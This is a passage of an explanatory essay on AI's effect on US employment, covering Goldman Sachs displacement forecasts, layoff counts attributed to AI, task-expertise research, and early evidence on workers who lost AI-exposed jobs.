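In August 2025, Goldman estimated that AI could displace 6% to 7% of US workers. Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong thought the figure could range from 3% to 14% under other assumptions (Goldman Sachs, *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?*, 2025). They repeated the estimate in a January 2026 note (Edwards, *‘Humans could go the way of horses’*, 2026). By June the estimate had risen to about 9%, or 15 million people over ten years.

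The increase came from a change in how Briggs converted AI's productivity gain into job losses, not from new evidence about AI. He assumed throughout that AI would raise labour productivity by 15% once firms had fully adopted it. According to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026), the old method counted the "stock" of unemployed workers and the new one counted the "flow" of workers out of their jobs. If six workers in every 100 lose their jobs over a year and each takes four months to find another, only about two are unemployed at any one time. Counting the unemployed also misses anyone who gives up looking for work.

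Zhao gives the ratios behind the October version of the forecast. In the past, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology added 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points to job losses and lowered hiring by about 0.2 points. For a 15% gain, the upper figure gives:

15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers displaced

15 × 0.2 = 3% less employment because of slower hiring

The 9% is therefore the top of a range that starts at 7.5%. The forecast also depends heavily on the 15% gain, since a 30% gain would displace twice as many people. In its August 2025 article, Goldman also estimated that only 2.5% of US employment would be at risk if firms throughout the economy adopted the AI uses of that time and cut jobs in proportion to the efficiency gains. But AI systems can do much more now than they could then.

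The ratio of 0.6 comes from earlier technologies, so the calculation assumes that AI will displace as many workers for each point of productivity as they did. That is a reasonable starting point, but it means Goldman's forecast isn't independent evidence that AI will resemble earlier technologies.

"Displaced" also has a broader meaning here than in the April study, which counted only people whose employers had cut their jobs. In the Goldman Sachs podcast, recorded in June, Briggs spoke of 15 million workers "leaving or being displaced from their positions," so some may leave by choice. He also described them as "reallocated to new positions," and Lichtenberg points out that by October he was calling them displaced. If all 15 million lost $27,500 each over a decade, as Carol did in the $50,000 example, the total would be about $410 billion. If a third of them left for something better, it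 would be about $275 billion.

Briggs expects the effect on unemployment to stay below one percentage point in any year. If 9% of workers lose their jobs over ten years, that is 0.9% a year, so unemployment would rise by about 0.9 points even if each of them took a full year to find work. If they took four months, as Carol did, it would rise by 0.3 points. Millions of people could still suffer lasting pay losses, because those who take worse jobs no longer count as unemployed.

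### Twenty-five occupations that technology shrank

Briggs's note of 22 October 2026 covers 25 disrupted occupations, which lost about 25% of their jobs on average within five years. They include meter readers, film projectionists, dockworkers and insurance underwriters as well as clerks and typists. Zhao reports that photo processors lost the most, nearly 60%.

In 17 of the 25 occupations, more of the decline came from people leaving jobs than from firms hiring less. A hypothetical occupation of 1,000 workers, where hires used to equal departures, shows how much the average changes Briggs found would matter over five years.

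| Change in annual rates | Workers left after five years |
|---|---|
| Hiring 0.7 points lower | 965 |
| Departures 3.8 points higher | 824 |
| Both | 794 |

The two changes together shrink the occupation by about 21%, close to the 25% that Briggs found. Most of the decline comes from departures, so he recommends watching layoffs as well as hiring plans for signs that AI is displacing people.

Departures include people who quit, though, so a 25% fall in employment doesn't mean that employers laid off a quarter of the workers. The typist who became a receptionist before the layoffs would count as a departure. An occupation can also shrink through retirement. If 3% of its workers retire each year and nobody replaces them, it loses 14% of its jobs in five years without any layoffs. A 25% fall is faster than that, so some workers probably had to leave.

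Briggs chose these occupations because technology had sharply reduced demand for their workers, so a large average decline was almost inevitable. Goldman treats the result as closer to an upper limit for the occupations that AI affects most. The result shows how fast a badly affected occupation can shrink, but not how many occupations AI will affect that severely.

So far AI seems to have worked differently, with firms cutting back on hiring young people more than on existing staff. If that continues, AI will displace fewer workers than the historical ratio implies. Premise 3 would then be weaker, but more people would be in the position of Maya, the graduate who never got the claims job.

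### How many jobs come back

On the same podcast, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave an estimate that sounds much lower. He expects some net job losses from AI within five years, but "less than two to four percent". He named customer service and back-office work, which together employ eight or nine million Americans, as the most vulnerable.

Acemoglu's figure is for net losses, meaning jobs destroyed minus jobs created, while Briggs's 9% leaves out new jobs. If AI eliminated nine jobs in every 100 and led to seven new ones, Briggs would count nine and Acemoglu two. Their forecasts also cover different periods, so both could be right. Acemoglu is more pessimistic than Briggs about whether enough new jobs will appear.

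Briggs expects new jobs to absorb everyone in the long run. He says the US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million. If AI raised job creation by 5%, the economy would create 1.5 million more jobs a year, or 15 million over ten years, enough to match his displacement estimate.

Acemoglu replies that no economic law makes job creation keep up with job destruction. He says job creation has mostly fallen short since the late 1970s, and workers without degrees have suffered much of the harm. He expects larger net job losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep investing in AI that replaces workers instead of AI that helps them. Combining AI with robots could make the losses much worse, because physical tasks make up about half of US work.

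This disagreement matters less to someone like Carol than it seems. Even if the economy creates as many jobs as it destroys, an insurance clerk in Ohio who loses her job gains nothing from a new engineering job in Texas unless she can do it or it draws workers out of jobs she could do.

### Slow adoption

Thompson, the other MIT guest on the podcast, is less convinced that AI will displace many workers. An AI system may be capable of a task but unable to get the information it needs. Even a task that looks simple, such as checking in patients at a doctor's office, can require access to private records if a patient asks a medical question. Even with the records, a sufficiently reliable system may cost more to run than the receptionist. Large firms can spread that cost over many users, so Thompson expects them to automate well before small ones, and he thinks some tasks will never be worth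 automating.

AI differs from earlier technologies partly in its reliability. A spreadsheet does few things but almost never makes arithmetic errors, so an office can build a process around it and stop checking the results. AI can do far more, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Thompson thinks this makes it better suited to helping workers than to replacing them. Acemoglu argues that most employers are waiting for dependable applications, something like an AI version of Microsoft Office.

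These are good reasons to expect a delay, but adoption is clearly rising. In August 2025, Goldman cited a survey in which 9.3% of US companies had recently used generative AI in production. Its October 2026 figure for establishments using AI in some of their regular work was 23%, though the two measures may not be strictly comparable.

A slower transition would also let firms cut more of the jobs as people retire. Fewer workers could then be displaced even if AI eventually eliminates just as many jobs, unless firms save their cuts for a recession, as they seem to have done in the past.

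### When the abstract work is exposed too

If premise 3 is true and AI displaces millions of people, whether they end up like Carol depends on what other work they can get. The workers who recovered best in the April study tended to move up into abstract work, most of which earlier machines couldn't do.

AI can now do some of that work. Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *DAYJOB*, tested AI systems on 130 tasks written by professionals in finance and healthcare. The tasks would take a professional an average of 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 hours in finance. In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop an investment fund's first reports from going to a new client. Somebody had entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appeared to be worth $26 million. The request doesn't mention the mistake,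 so the system had to find it among 13 files and recommend holding back the reports. In Carol's office, the person who decided what she should type would have done that job.

Each task has a long list of criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them. In September 2026 the best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. Claude Opus 5, an earlier version, passed 8.4% and 11.3%. Results for spreadsheet work are similar. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested systems on 70 realistic workplace requests, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, meeting every criterion in 38.3% of attempts.

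A 24% pass rate makes AI look further from professional work than it is. The typical finance task has about 57 criteria, and an analyst who met each of them 99% of the time, with mistakes falling at random, would pass only 56% of attempts. When Finley and colleagues accepted attempts that met at least 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 passed about 60%. But that threshold is too generous, because the criteria don't all matter equally, and a system could meet nearly all of them and still let the $26 million mistake through.

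AI can also displace analysts even if it isn't reliable enough to work alone. Suppose eight analysts each spend 16 hours on a report. If AI drafts each report and an analyst needs four hours to check and correct it, two analysts can do the work of eight. The other six lose their jobs unless the firm finds much more work for them, and other firms using the same AI will also need fewer analysts. This would resemble what happened to typists, except that analysts already did abstract work.

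AI's breadth makes it harder for displaced workers to find a similar occupation that is safe from it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. Across all models tested, the workers rated the output usable without edits 60% of the time. The rate ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered only tasks involving text. The success rate was only about seven percentage points lower for tasks that took a person ten times as long.

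Thompson, who worked on this study, finds the gradual improvement encouraging because workers can see the change coming. He compares AI to a rising tide rather than a sudden wave. Early warning could help a 30-year-old clerk who has time to retrain, but this kind of change also affects more jobs. The best models' success rate on tasks lasting an hour and a half rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. They call this a particularly fast scenario, since progress might slow.

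Losing the route into abstract work could increase the losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 25 of 100 displaced typists in the 1990s moved up and their real pay grew by 22% over ten years, while the other 75 moved sideways or down and theirs grew by 6%. The average is 10%, the same as Carol's. If only 10 could move up, the average would be 7.6%, and the gap with Denise would widen from 10 points to 12.4.

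People displaced from office work could also move into physical work, which AI alone can't do. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) estimates that the US will need roughly 500,000 more workers by 2030, including electricians and lineworkers, to meet growing demand for power. But Evan Tylenda, a Goldman analyst, thinks displaced knowledge workers may be poorly suited to the jobs most in demand. Many of those jobs, such as cleaning and home healthcare, are also badly paid. A 50-year-old payroll clerk who becomes a home health aide may be safe from losing her job to AI again, but she could lose far more than 3% of her pay.

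Lichtenberg reports that, in Goldman's first data, people who lost AI-exposed jobs tended to move into other AI-exposed jobs. Many therefore seem to have stayed closer to their old work, which may protect their pay for now but leave them at risk of another layoff.

### New occupations

Technology has also created a lot of work that nobody predicted. Briggs and Dong estimate that about 60% of US workers are in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. More than 6 million work in computer-related occupations that are only a few decades old. AI could create occupations directly, such as building AI systems, or indirectly, by making people richer so that they spend more on things like tutoring and pet care.

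New occupations can replace lost jobs without making up for what displaced workers lost, because different people may fill the new jobs. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises research by David Autor and colleagues that used census records to identify who does new kinds of work. Between 2011 and 2023, 18% of US workers held jobs introduced since 1970. These jobs paid more than older ones for similar workers, and the pay advantage was four times as large when the new work came from technology.

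But workers under 30 were the most likely to hold such jobs, and those aged 55 to 64 the least. More educated workers were also more likely to have them. In 1950 much of the new work was in factories and offices, where people without degrees could get it. Recently most of it has been professional or managerial, while new work for people without degrees has more often been in health and personal services, which tend to pay less.

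Earlier technologies' strong record of creating jobs supports Briggs's view that AI won't cause permanent mass unemployment, but it is weaker evidence against scarring. The typists in the April study lived through a boom in new computer jobs, and their earnings still fell behind. To cause less scarring, AI would have to create jobs that are easier for older and less educated workers to enter than the computer jobs of the 1990s were.

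### Help for beginners

AI itself might make those moves easier. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which Noy and Zhang randomly gave some of 453 marketers and grant writers access to ChatGPT. The paper reports that those with access wrote faster and better, and that the weaker writers gained the most. Word processors probably did less to help a typist with unfamiliar work. They could correct a claims assistant's spelling, but couldn't explain an insurance policy or draft a reply to a difficult customer.

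If the same holds for other work, displaced workers could catch up faster in a new occupation. Suppose new claims assistants used to take three years to become as good as experienced ones, and now take one year. A clerk who moves into that job at 45 would then spend two fewer years on beginner's pay.

But the same tool also reduces the value of experience. If anyone can become a good claims assistant in a year, insurers have less reason to pay extra for someone who has done the job for ten. The displaced clerk would get the job more easily, but it would be worth less to her. Which effect is larger depends on which parts of the job AI takes over.

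### Expert and inexpert tasks

Thompson's examples of proofreaders and taxi drivers come from research he did with Autor. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, start from two ideas. People need expertise to do difficult tasks, and most jobs combine difficult tasks with easy ones that are hard to hand to someone else. In their model, a worker with expertise *e* can do a task of difficulty *t* only if:

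e ≥ t

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 1, and machines can do every specialised task up to a level *I*. Anyone can do the remaining generic tasks, such as greeting customers. For an occupation whose hardest task has difficulty *d*, there are two possibilities:

- If *d* is greater than *I*, the occupation still needs experts. Machines do their simpler work, which makes them more productive, and their pay rises.
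- If *d* is no greater than *I*, only generic tasks are left. Anyone can now do the job, so more people enter it and pay falls.

An occupation can gain from one technology and lose from the next. If a bookkeeper's hardest task is at 0.6, software that raises *I* from 0.3 to 0.5 increases her pay. If AI then raises *I* to 0.7, it removes the reason employers paid her more than an unskilled worker.

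To test the model, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of jobs in 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They treated tasks described in rare, specialised words as requiring more expertise. They compared these changes in tasks with changes in pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Two kinds of clerk, both heavily exposed to computers, saw opposite changes in pay and employment.

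| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with harder problems. The number of accounting clerks fell by 31%, while their average pay rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost expert tasks, such as working out prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their number nearly tripled and their pay fell by 13%. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across the 303 occupations.

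These results complicate premise 2. Bookkeepers are on Goldman's October list of disrupted occupations, yet those who remained in the occupation earned much more than bookkeepers had in 1980, so demand for bookkeeping skills as a whole didn't simply collapse. The ability to do the simpler parts of the job probably lost value, and bookkeepers who could do only those parts were likely the ones who lost their jobs. Some of the 39% may also come from the lowest-paid bookkeepers leaving, which raises average pay even if nobody gets a raise.

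Like the taxi drivers, the inventory clerks fall outside the April study because their occupation grew. If AI mostly takes over expert tasks, much of the harm could fall on workers in growing occupations, and a count of layoffs would miss it.

### Which tasks AI is taking

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey applied the same idea to AI, using hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that advertisements for occupations highly exposed to AI fell by 6.1% on average after ChatGPT's release. Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled parts of a job, as with a human resources specialist who no longer does paperwork, but fell where AI could do the specialised parts, as with junior software engineers.

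Klein Teeselink and Carey found that only automation that lowered the expertise a job required predicted both stagnant pay and job losses, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of the research. Autor and Thompson had a similar result for pay, but found that occupations that came to require less expertise gained workers from 1980 to 2018.

Time may explain the difference. Cheap navigation took years to bring large numbers of new drivers into the taxi business, and the advertisements cover only the first few years of AI. Another possible explanation is that AI takes over more of each job. Autor and Thompson found that occupations that lost tasks also lost workers, separately from any change in expertise. If AI removes many tasks from a job, including the hardest ones, employment and pay could fall together, leaving workers in a situation closer to Carol's than to the bookkeepers'.

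PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), a consultancy's report that draws on Klein Teeselink and Carey's method, estimates that AI could lower the expertise required in about half of advertised jobs worldwide and raise it in about a quarter. Many employers have yet to use AI in these ways.

### What a similar scar would look like

Premise 4 is most convincing for clerks. Payroll clerks, order clerks and data-entry workers were on Goldman's list of occupations that technology had shrunk, and AI can now do many of the tasks that computers left to them. If they lose their jobs, other employers will probably also need fewer people for the same work, just as every office in Carol's city stopped needing typists. The record since 1980 is a weaker guide for financial analysts or junior software engineers. They start with more education and savings than typists did, but AI may also be able to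 do much of the work they would move into.

A later study could find a smaller earnings gap for AI than Mei and Rindels found for earlier technologies, even if workers were worse off. Their measure compares displaced workers with people who kept their jobs. Suppose the displaced workers' pay grows by 7.6% over ten years, as in the earlier example, but AI also weakens the bargaining power of office workers who keep their jobs, so Denise's pay grows by 12% instead of 20%. The gap would be 4.4 points, less than half the gap in the April study, even though both groups' pay had grown more slowly than before.

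## Layoffs blamed on AI in 2026 and how the study was received

How much lasting harm AI does will depend partly on how many people it displaces, and by April 2026 many Americans already feared the number would be huge. In early February the AI executive Matt Shumer published an essay that urged white-collar workers to be afraid and compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached an unprepared country. The essay drew 85 million views on X, according to *The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026). On 22 February Citrini Research, a finance newsletter, published an imagined crisis in which AI agents replace software engineers and middle managers, high earners default on their mortgages, and unemployment passes 10%. The Dow Jones share index fell 1.66% the next day.

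Several financial firms replied that the scenario made little economic sense. Citadel Securities pointed out that demand for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. But that same week the payments company Block announced it would cut 40% of its staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas published its *Challenger Report March 2026* (2026) on 2 April, four days before Mei and Rindels' note. The firm, which companies pay to help their laid-off staff find work, counts announced job cuts each month. It counted 60,620 in March, including 18,720 at technology companies. Employers blamed AI for 15,341 cuts, or 25% of the total, more than they attributed to any other cause.

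The March total was 78% lower than a year earlier, but March 2025 had included about 217,000 government cuts. Without government jobs, the total barely changed, from about 58,300 in March 2025 to 59,500 in March 2026. But employers cited AI for 13% of cuts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 5% in 2025.

### How Challenger counts

Challenger sorts announced cuts by industry, location and the employer's stated reason. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, says Challenger's count is based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments and advises interpreting it with caution.

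The March figures call for caution partly because the cuts they count didn't necessarily happen in March. Most of that month's technology total came from Dell, whose annual filing showed a smaller workforce. The filing covered a year that had already ended, so many of the workers had probably left months earlier. Procter & Gamble, by contrast, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. Some of the people in the count will never be laid off, because they will take early retirement or another offer to leave.

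Each cut also gets only one reason, even if it had two causes, like that of the bank teller who lost her job to both a merger and online banking. The March figures for the various reasons add up to exactly 60,620, the month's total. "Technological update (automation)" is a separate heading from AI, so whether a cut is counted under one or the other can depend on the wording of a press release.

Announcements cover only a small part of all layoffs. A small firm that lets two clerks go has no reason to announce it. Employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Labor Department figures cited in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Challenger's totals imply an average of about 48,000 announced cuts a month in August and September, or 3% of the September layoffs.

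### Why employers might blame AI

Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that Challenger's count reflects what employers say in their announcements and doesn't independently measure the cause of each cut. Employers have reasons to overstate AI's role, because investors would rather hear that a company needs fewer people thanks to its technology than that it hired too many. Block's shares rose nearly 14% the day after Dorsey's announcement.

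Many companies did hire too many people. Bloomberg's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025) quotes Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, as saying that some industries were correcting after the pandemic hiring boom. In the firm's *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026), he blamed the technology industry's job losses on a rapid move into AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade."

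Suppose an insurer has 300 claims handlers but only enough work for 230. It buys an AI system that can do the work of 30 more, and lays off 100 people. AI accounts for 30 of those layoffs. If the chief executive attributes them all to AI, Challenger will count 100 AI layoffs. If the company cites only "restructuring," Challenger will count none. An employer might prefer the vaguer word to avoid angering its staff or customers, and restructuring accounted for 37,916 cuts in the first quarter, more than AI did. The true number of people displaced by AI could therefore be higher or lower than the reported one.

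AI can also lead to layoffs without doing the workers' jobs. "Companies are shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs," Andy Challenger said in the March report. HR Grapevine cites reports that Oracle would cut up to 30,000 jobs to pay for data centres. An accountant laid off to free up money for AI is in much the same position as Ruth, the canteen cook, because other companies still need accountants. If AI had learned to do her work, she would be in Carol's position. Both can count as AI layoffs, but the April study's main explanation for lasting losses, falling demand for the worker's skills, applies only in the second case.

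Even people who lose their jobs may not know whether AI was the cause. Nicole James was head of content at an animation studio until 2023, when it became an AI studio and laid off half its staff. She told Lichtenberg that she might be more a victim of a slump in entertainment than of AI. By February 2026 she still hadn't found full-time work and was supporting herself with a retail job.

### Peng's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month

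On 6 April, the day the Mei and Rindels note came out, Fortune also covered a note by their colleague Elsie Peng that didn't rely on employers' explanations. Peng estimated that over the past year AI had eliminated about 25,000 US jobs a month by replacing workers and added about 9,000 by making other workers more productive, for a net loss of 16,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*).

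To separate substitution from augmentation, Peng combined standard scores for exposure to AI with an index by International Monetary Fund economists of how well AI complements human work. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors score high on substitution because AI can do most of their core tasks. Doctors, lawyers and construction managers score high on augmentation because AI can do some of their tasks, but the job still needs a person's judgement or presence.

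Peng then used a regression to infer how many jobs AI had added or removed. The Fortune story doesn't give the equation, but a made-up example shows the general idea. Suppose 15 million people work in occupations that AI could largely take over, and employment in those occupations falls 2% behind employment in similar but less exposed ones over a year. If AI caused the whole gap, it eliminated 300,000 jobs, or 25,000 a month.

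A correction after the pandemic hiring boom would also widen the gap if companies had overhired in occupations exposed to AI. Unless Peng controlled for this, the estimated effect of AI would include that widening. Peng's team thought the true effect on total employment was probably smaller than their estimate, because they hadn't fully counted the hiring for data centres and power systems or the extra demand that arises when AI makes products cheaper.

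A net loss of 16,000 jobs a month is 192,000 a year, or a little over 0.1% of US jobs. The gross figure of 25,000 a month is more than five times the monthly average of roughly 4,600 announced cuts that employers blamed on AI in 2025, by Challenger's count. The two figures are compatible because Peng's includes jobs that companies never filled. Peng's estimate therefore includes Maya, the graduate who didn't get the claims job, while Challenger's count does not.

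By the end of May, Goldman had lowered its estimate of the net loss to about 11,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg attributes the change almost entirely to data-centre construction, which was adding about 9,000 jobs a month. So the lower figure doesn't mean that AI was replacing fewer office workers.

### How people read the April study

Readers who had just seen that AI was cutting 16,000 jobs a month could assume that the study of lasting losses was also about AI. The headlines encouraged this assumption. CNN's began "Losing your job to AI," and Wilkins, in *People Who Lose Their Job to AI*, predicted "a world of pain" for them. Readers of both stories learn further down that the evidence comes from earlier technologies, but many people read only the headline.

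HR Grapevine wasn't alone in thinking that the note was about tech-industry staff, since Yahoo Finance's headline made the same mistake. HR Grapevine also set the note beside Challenger's count of 52,000 technology job cuts in the first quarter. (It reported that technology cuts in March were up 40% on the year. That was the increase for the whole quarter, and March alone was up 24%.)

A software engineer laid off in 2026 usually has a degree and lives in a city, and the April study found that educated and urban workers lost about half as much as others. Software engineering had also grown for most of the period the study covers. A payroll clerk at a hospital is much more like the people Mei and Rindels followed, but she would assume that a headline about tech workers had nothing to do with her.

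The OECD's AI incident monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system has already caused harm, from hazards, in which it could. It lists the study as an incident, but a warning based on earlier technologies belongs under hazards at most. Counts of AI harms based on the monitor's incident list therefore include at least one that AI didn't cause.

Wilkins raised a better objection, that the word "scarring" makes a social outcome sound natural. He argues that governments could change the outcome by requiring severance pay, taxing automation, funding job placement or giving workers more say in company decisions. The April study can't show whether he is right, because it covers one country and the news stories report no comparison between policies. Other evidence partly supports him. Longer retraining helped Americans displaced by trade, but severance pay did little for wages in one study,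 and Germany's safety net didn't prevent large losses. Policy can probably reduce the lasting damage to pay, but replacing lost income for a few months won't be enough.

### Goldman's calmer note in May

On 14 May, Peng and Ronnie Walker, another Goldman economist, published a note with a more reassuring message. They measured mismatch, the share of job-seekers who would have to change occupation for every occupation to have the same number of openings per job-seeker. In its basic form the index is:

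mismatch = ½ × Σᵢ |occupation *i*'s share of job-seekers − its share of openings|

It had fallen since 2022 and was slightly below its pre-pandemic level. Peng and Walker credited AI with part of the improvement. Employers were short of secretaries, information clerks and sales representatives when ChatGPT came out, so the openings AI removed in those occupations were mostly ones that companies were struggling to fill. Peng and Walker called this first stage "fortuitously timed," according to Fortune.

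The index can improve while job-seekers' prospects get worse. Suppose 100 people are looking for work, 40 in offices and 60 elsewhere, and employers have 60 office openings and 40 others. Mismatch is 20%. If AI removes 20 of the office openings, only 80 openings remain for the 100 people. But half of those openings are now in offices, so mismatch falls to 10%.

Peng and Walker also found that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed to AI substitution had 12% fewer openings, relative to its 2019 average. Economists at the New York Fed, however, found little link between AI exposure and falling job advertisements, and found that advertisements for highly exposed jobs had started to fall before ChatGPT was released. The New York Fed used a single measure of exposure, while Goldman separated jobs that AI replaces from jobs that it assists. This difference could explain part of the disagreement,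 but not why the fall began so early.

This is consistent with the April study, which examined what happens to people after they lose a job. A laid-off clerk should find work more easily in a market with few surplus clerks, but Peng and Walker expected that advantage to end. They wrote that the next stage of AI "will likely require more adaptation by the workforce."

### AI layoffs from May to November

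Layoffs blamed on AI peaked the same month. The table shows Challenger's count for four months and for the year so far.

| 2026 | All announced cuts | Blamed on AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

The November figures for AI come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Subtracting October and November from the total leaves about 120,100 job cuts blamed on AI from January to September, more than twice the 54,836 in all of 2025. Only about 7,400 of the 120,100 came in August and September.

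The monthly swings probably depend mostly on when a few large companies announce their plans, since AI can't have displaced 30 times as many people in May as in October. In November, consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts, their highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had more cuts that month than any other state. If Challenger counted Procter & Gamble's whole plan at once, the November figure includes jobs that will last until 2030.

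November may still mark a change in which industries are cutting jobs. Andy Challenger said AI "was back in a big way," and this time consumer-products makers and insurers were citing it, as were technology companies, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their most in any month on record. They employ many of the clerks whose work most resembles Carol's.

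Goldman keeps its own count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. It stood at 136,000 in late May, after a record 21,900 in April. The update of 1 December, by Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs, put it at 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, with only about 1,200 in October. The October figure is very close to Challenger's 1,265, so the two counts probably draw on many of the same announcements and adding them together would count people twice.

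The same update estimated that data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs since 2022. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) warns against comparing the two figures directly, and the difference between them does not mean that AI has created 111,000 more jobs than it has destroyed. The layoff figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people quit. It also counts everyone laid off over three and a half years, including people who have since found other work. The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has risen above its normal trend, and many of those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

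Goldman's layoff count had almost stopped growing, but Dong wrote that AI's effect on the labour market had "become increasingly visible in recent months," according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). Both can be true if companies are mainly hiring less. Goldman found weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the industry-wide rate.

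### A delayed wave

Goldman's economists acknowledged in their 2027 outlook, published in mid-November, that the wave of AI layoffs many people had feared at the start of the year hadn't come. The layoff rate had "remained historically low." New claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest in the history of the series. The economists expected about one more year of little hiring and little firing before AI displacement began to have a larger effect.

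Sceptics have other explanations for why a wave of AI layoffs has not appeared. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that as AI does more of the core task, people spend more time checking and supervising it. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around or someone to share the blame when things go wrong.

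Low layoffs in 2026 fit all of these accounts, so they can't show which is right. It would count against Goldman's account if a recession came and companies cut AI-exposed jobs no faster than other jobs equally sensitive to the economy. Hanania's managers might also become less attached to their staff once their own jobs were at risk. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, but US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. One weak month proves little, but if it turns out to be the start of a downturn, the layoffs Goldman expects in later years could come sooner.

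## First evidence from people who lost AI-exposed jobs

On 29 October 2026, Mei published Goldman's first results on people who had lost AI-exposed jobs. Employers blamed AI for hardly any layoffs that month. Lichtenberg reports that people who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a new one. A year after losing their jobs, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed. Mei called these effects "comparable in magnitude" to those of earlier waves of technology.

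The extra month matches the April study, but the 10 points in October are a gap in unemployment after one year, rather than in earnings growth over ten years as in April. If 20 of every 100 other displaced workers were unemployed after one year, about 30 of every 100 from AI-exposed jobs would be.

The comparison groups may differ too. In April, Mei and Rindels compared typists like Carol with people displaced from more stable occupations, such as Ruth, the canteen cook. October's comparison group presumably includes machine operators and others whose occupations older technology is still shrinking. If those people also search for longer than Ruth would, a month's delay relative to them is slightly worse than the same delay in April.

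### A short delay for everyone or a long one for a few

The average job search can lengthen by only about a month even when 10 more people in 100 are still without work after a year. Suppose 100 people lose AI-exposed jobs and 90 of them find work as fast as anyone else. The other 10 would normally have needed three months, but they are still looking after twelve. Each of them has searched for nine extra months, which raises the average for all 100 people by 0.9 months.

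It seems more likely that most people from AI-exposed jobs lost little time and a minority searched for much longer than that everyone had a small delay. Suppose Ruth has a one-in-three chance of finding a job each month. Her search lasts three months on average, and she has a 1% chance of still looking after a year. If the monthly chance for someone from an AI-exposed job is one in four, the average search is four months and the chance of still looking after a year is 3%. That accounts for the extra month but only 2 of the 10 percentage points.

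The one-year figure has a timing problem, though. The interviews took place in January 2026, so only people who lost a job at the start of 2025 had lost it a full year earlier. Interviewers also record only the year of the job loss, which makes a January layoff hard to distinguish from a December one. Mei may have used people's status at the January interview to approximate the one-year figure, or followed some of them through later interviews, since the Census Bureau returns to many of the same households.

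The early interview date also affects the extra month. Joyce, an invented payroll clerk, loses her job in September 2025 and is still looking when the interviewer calls in January. Her search will eventually take nine months, but the interviewer can record only that it has lasted at least four. If researchers count it as four months, or leave her out because she hasn't found a job, they underestimate the average search. This probably shrinks the gap between the two groups, because more searches are cut off in the group that takes longer to find work. Some statistical methods can use the "at least four months" without treating the search as finished.

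### The Displaced Worker Survey of January 2026

Mei uses the Displaced Worker Survey, a set of extra questions in the Census Bureau's monthly survey of about 60,000 eligible households. One person can answer for the whole household, so some answers come from a spouse or parent who may not know exactly how long the job search took.

The official results came out on 27 August, two months before Mei's note. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 7.4 million people displaced from 2023 to 2025, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 67.6% of them were working again, about the same share as two years earlier, but the share who were unemployed had risen from 16.4% to 19.3%.

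These figures cover all displaced workers, including cooks, welders and shop assistants. Interviewers don't ask whether AI played a part, so the 7.4 million is not a count of people who lost jobs to AI.

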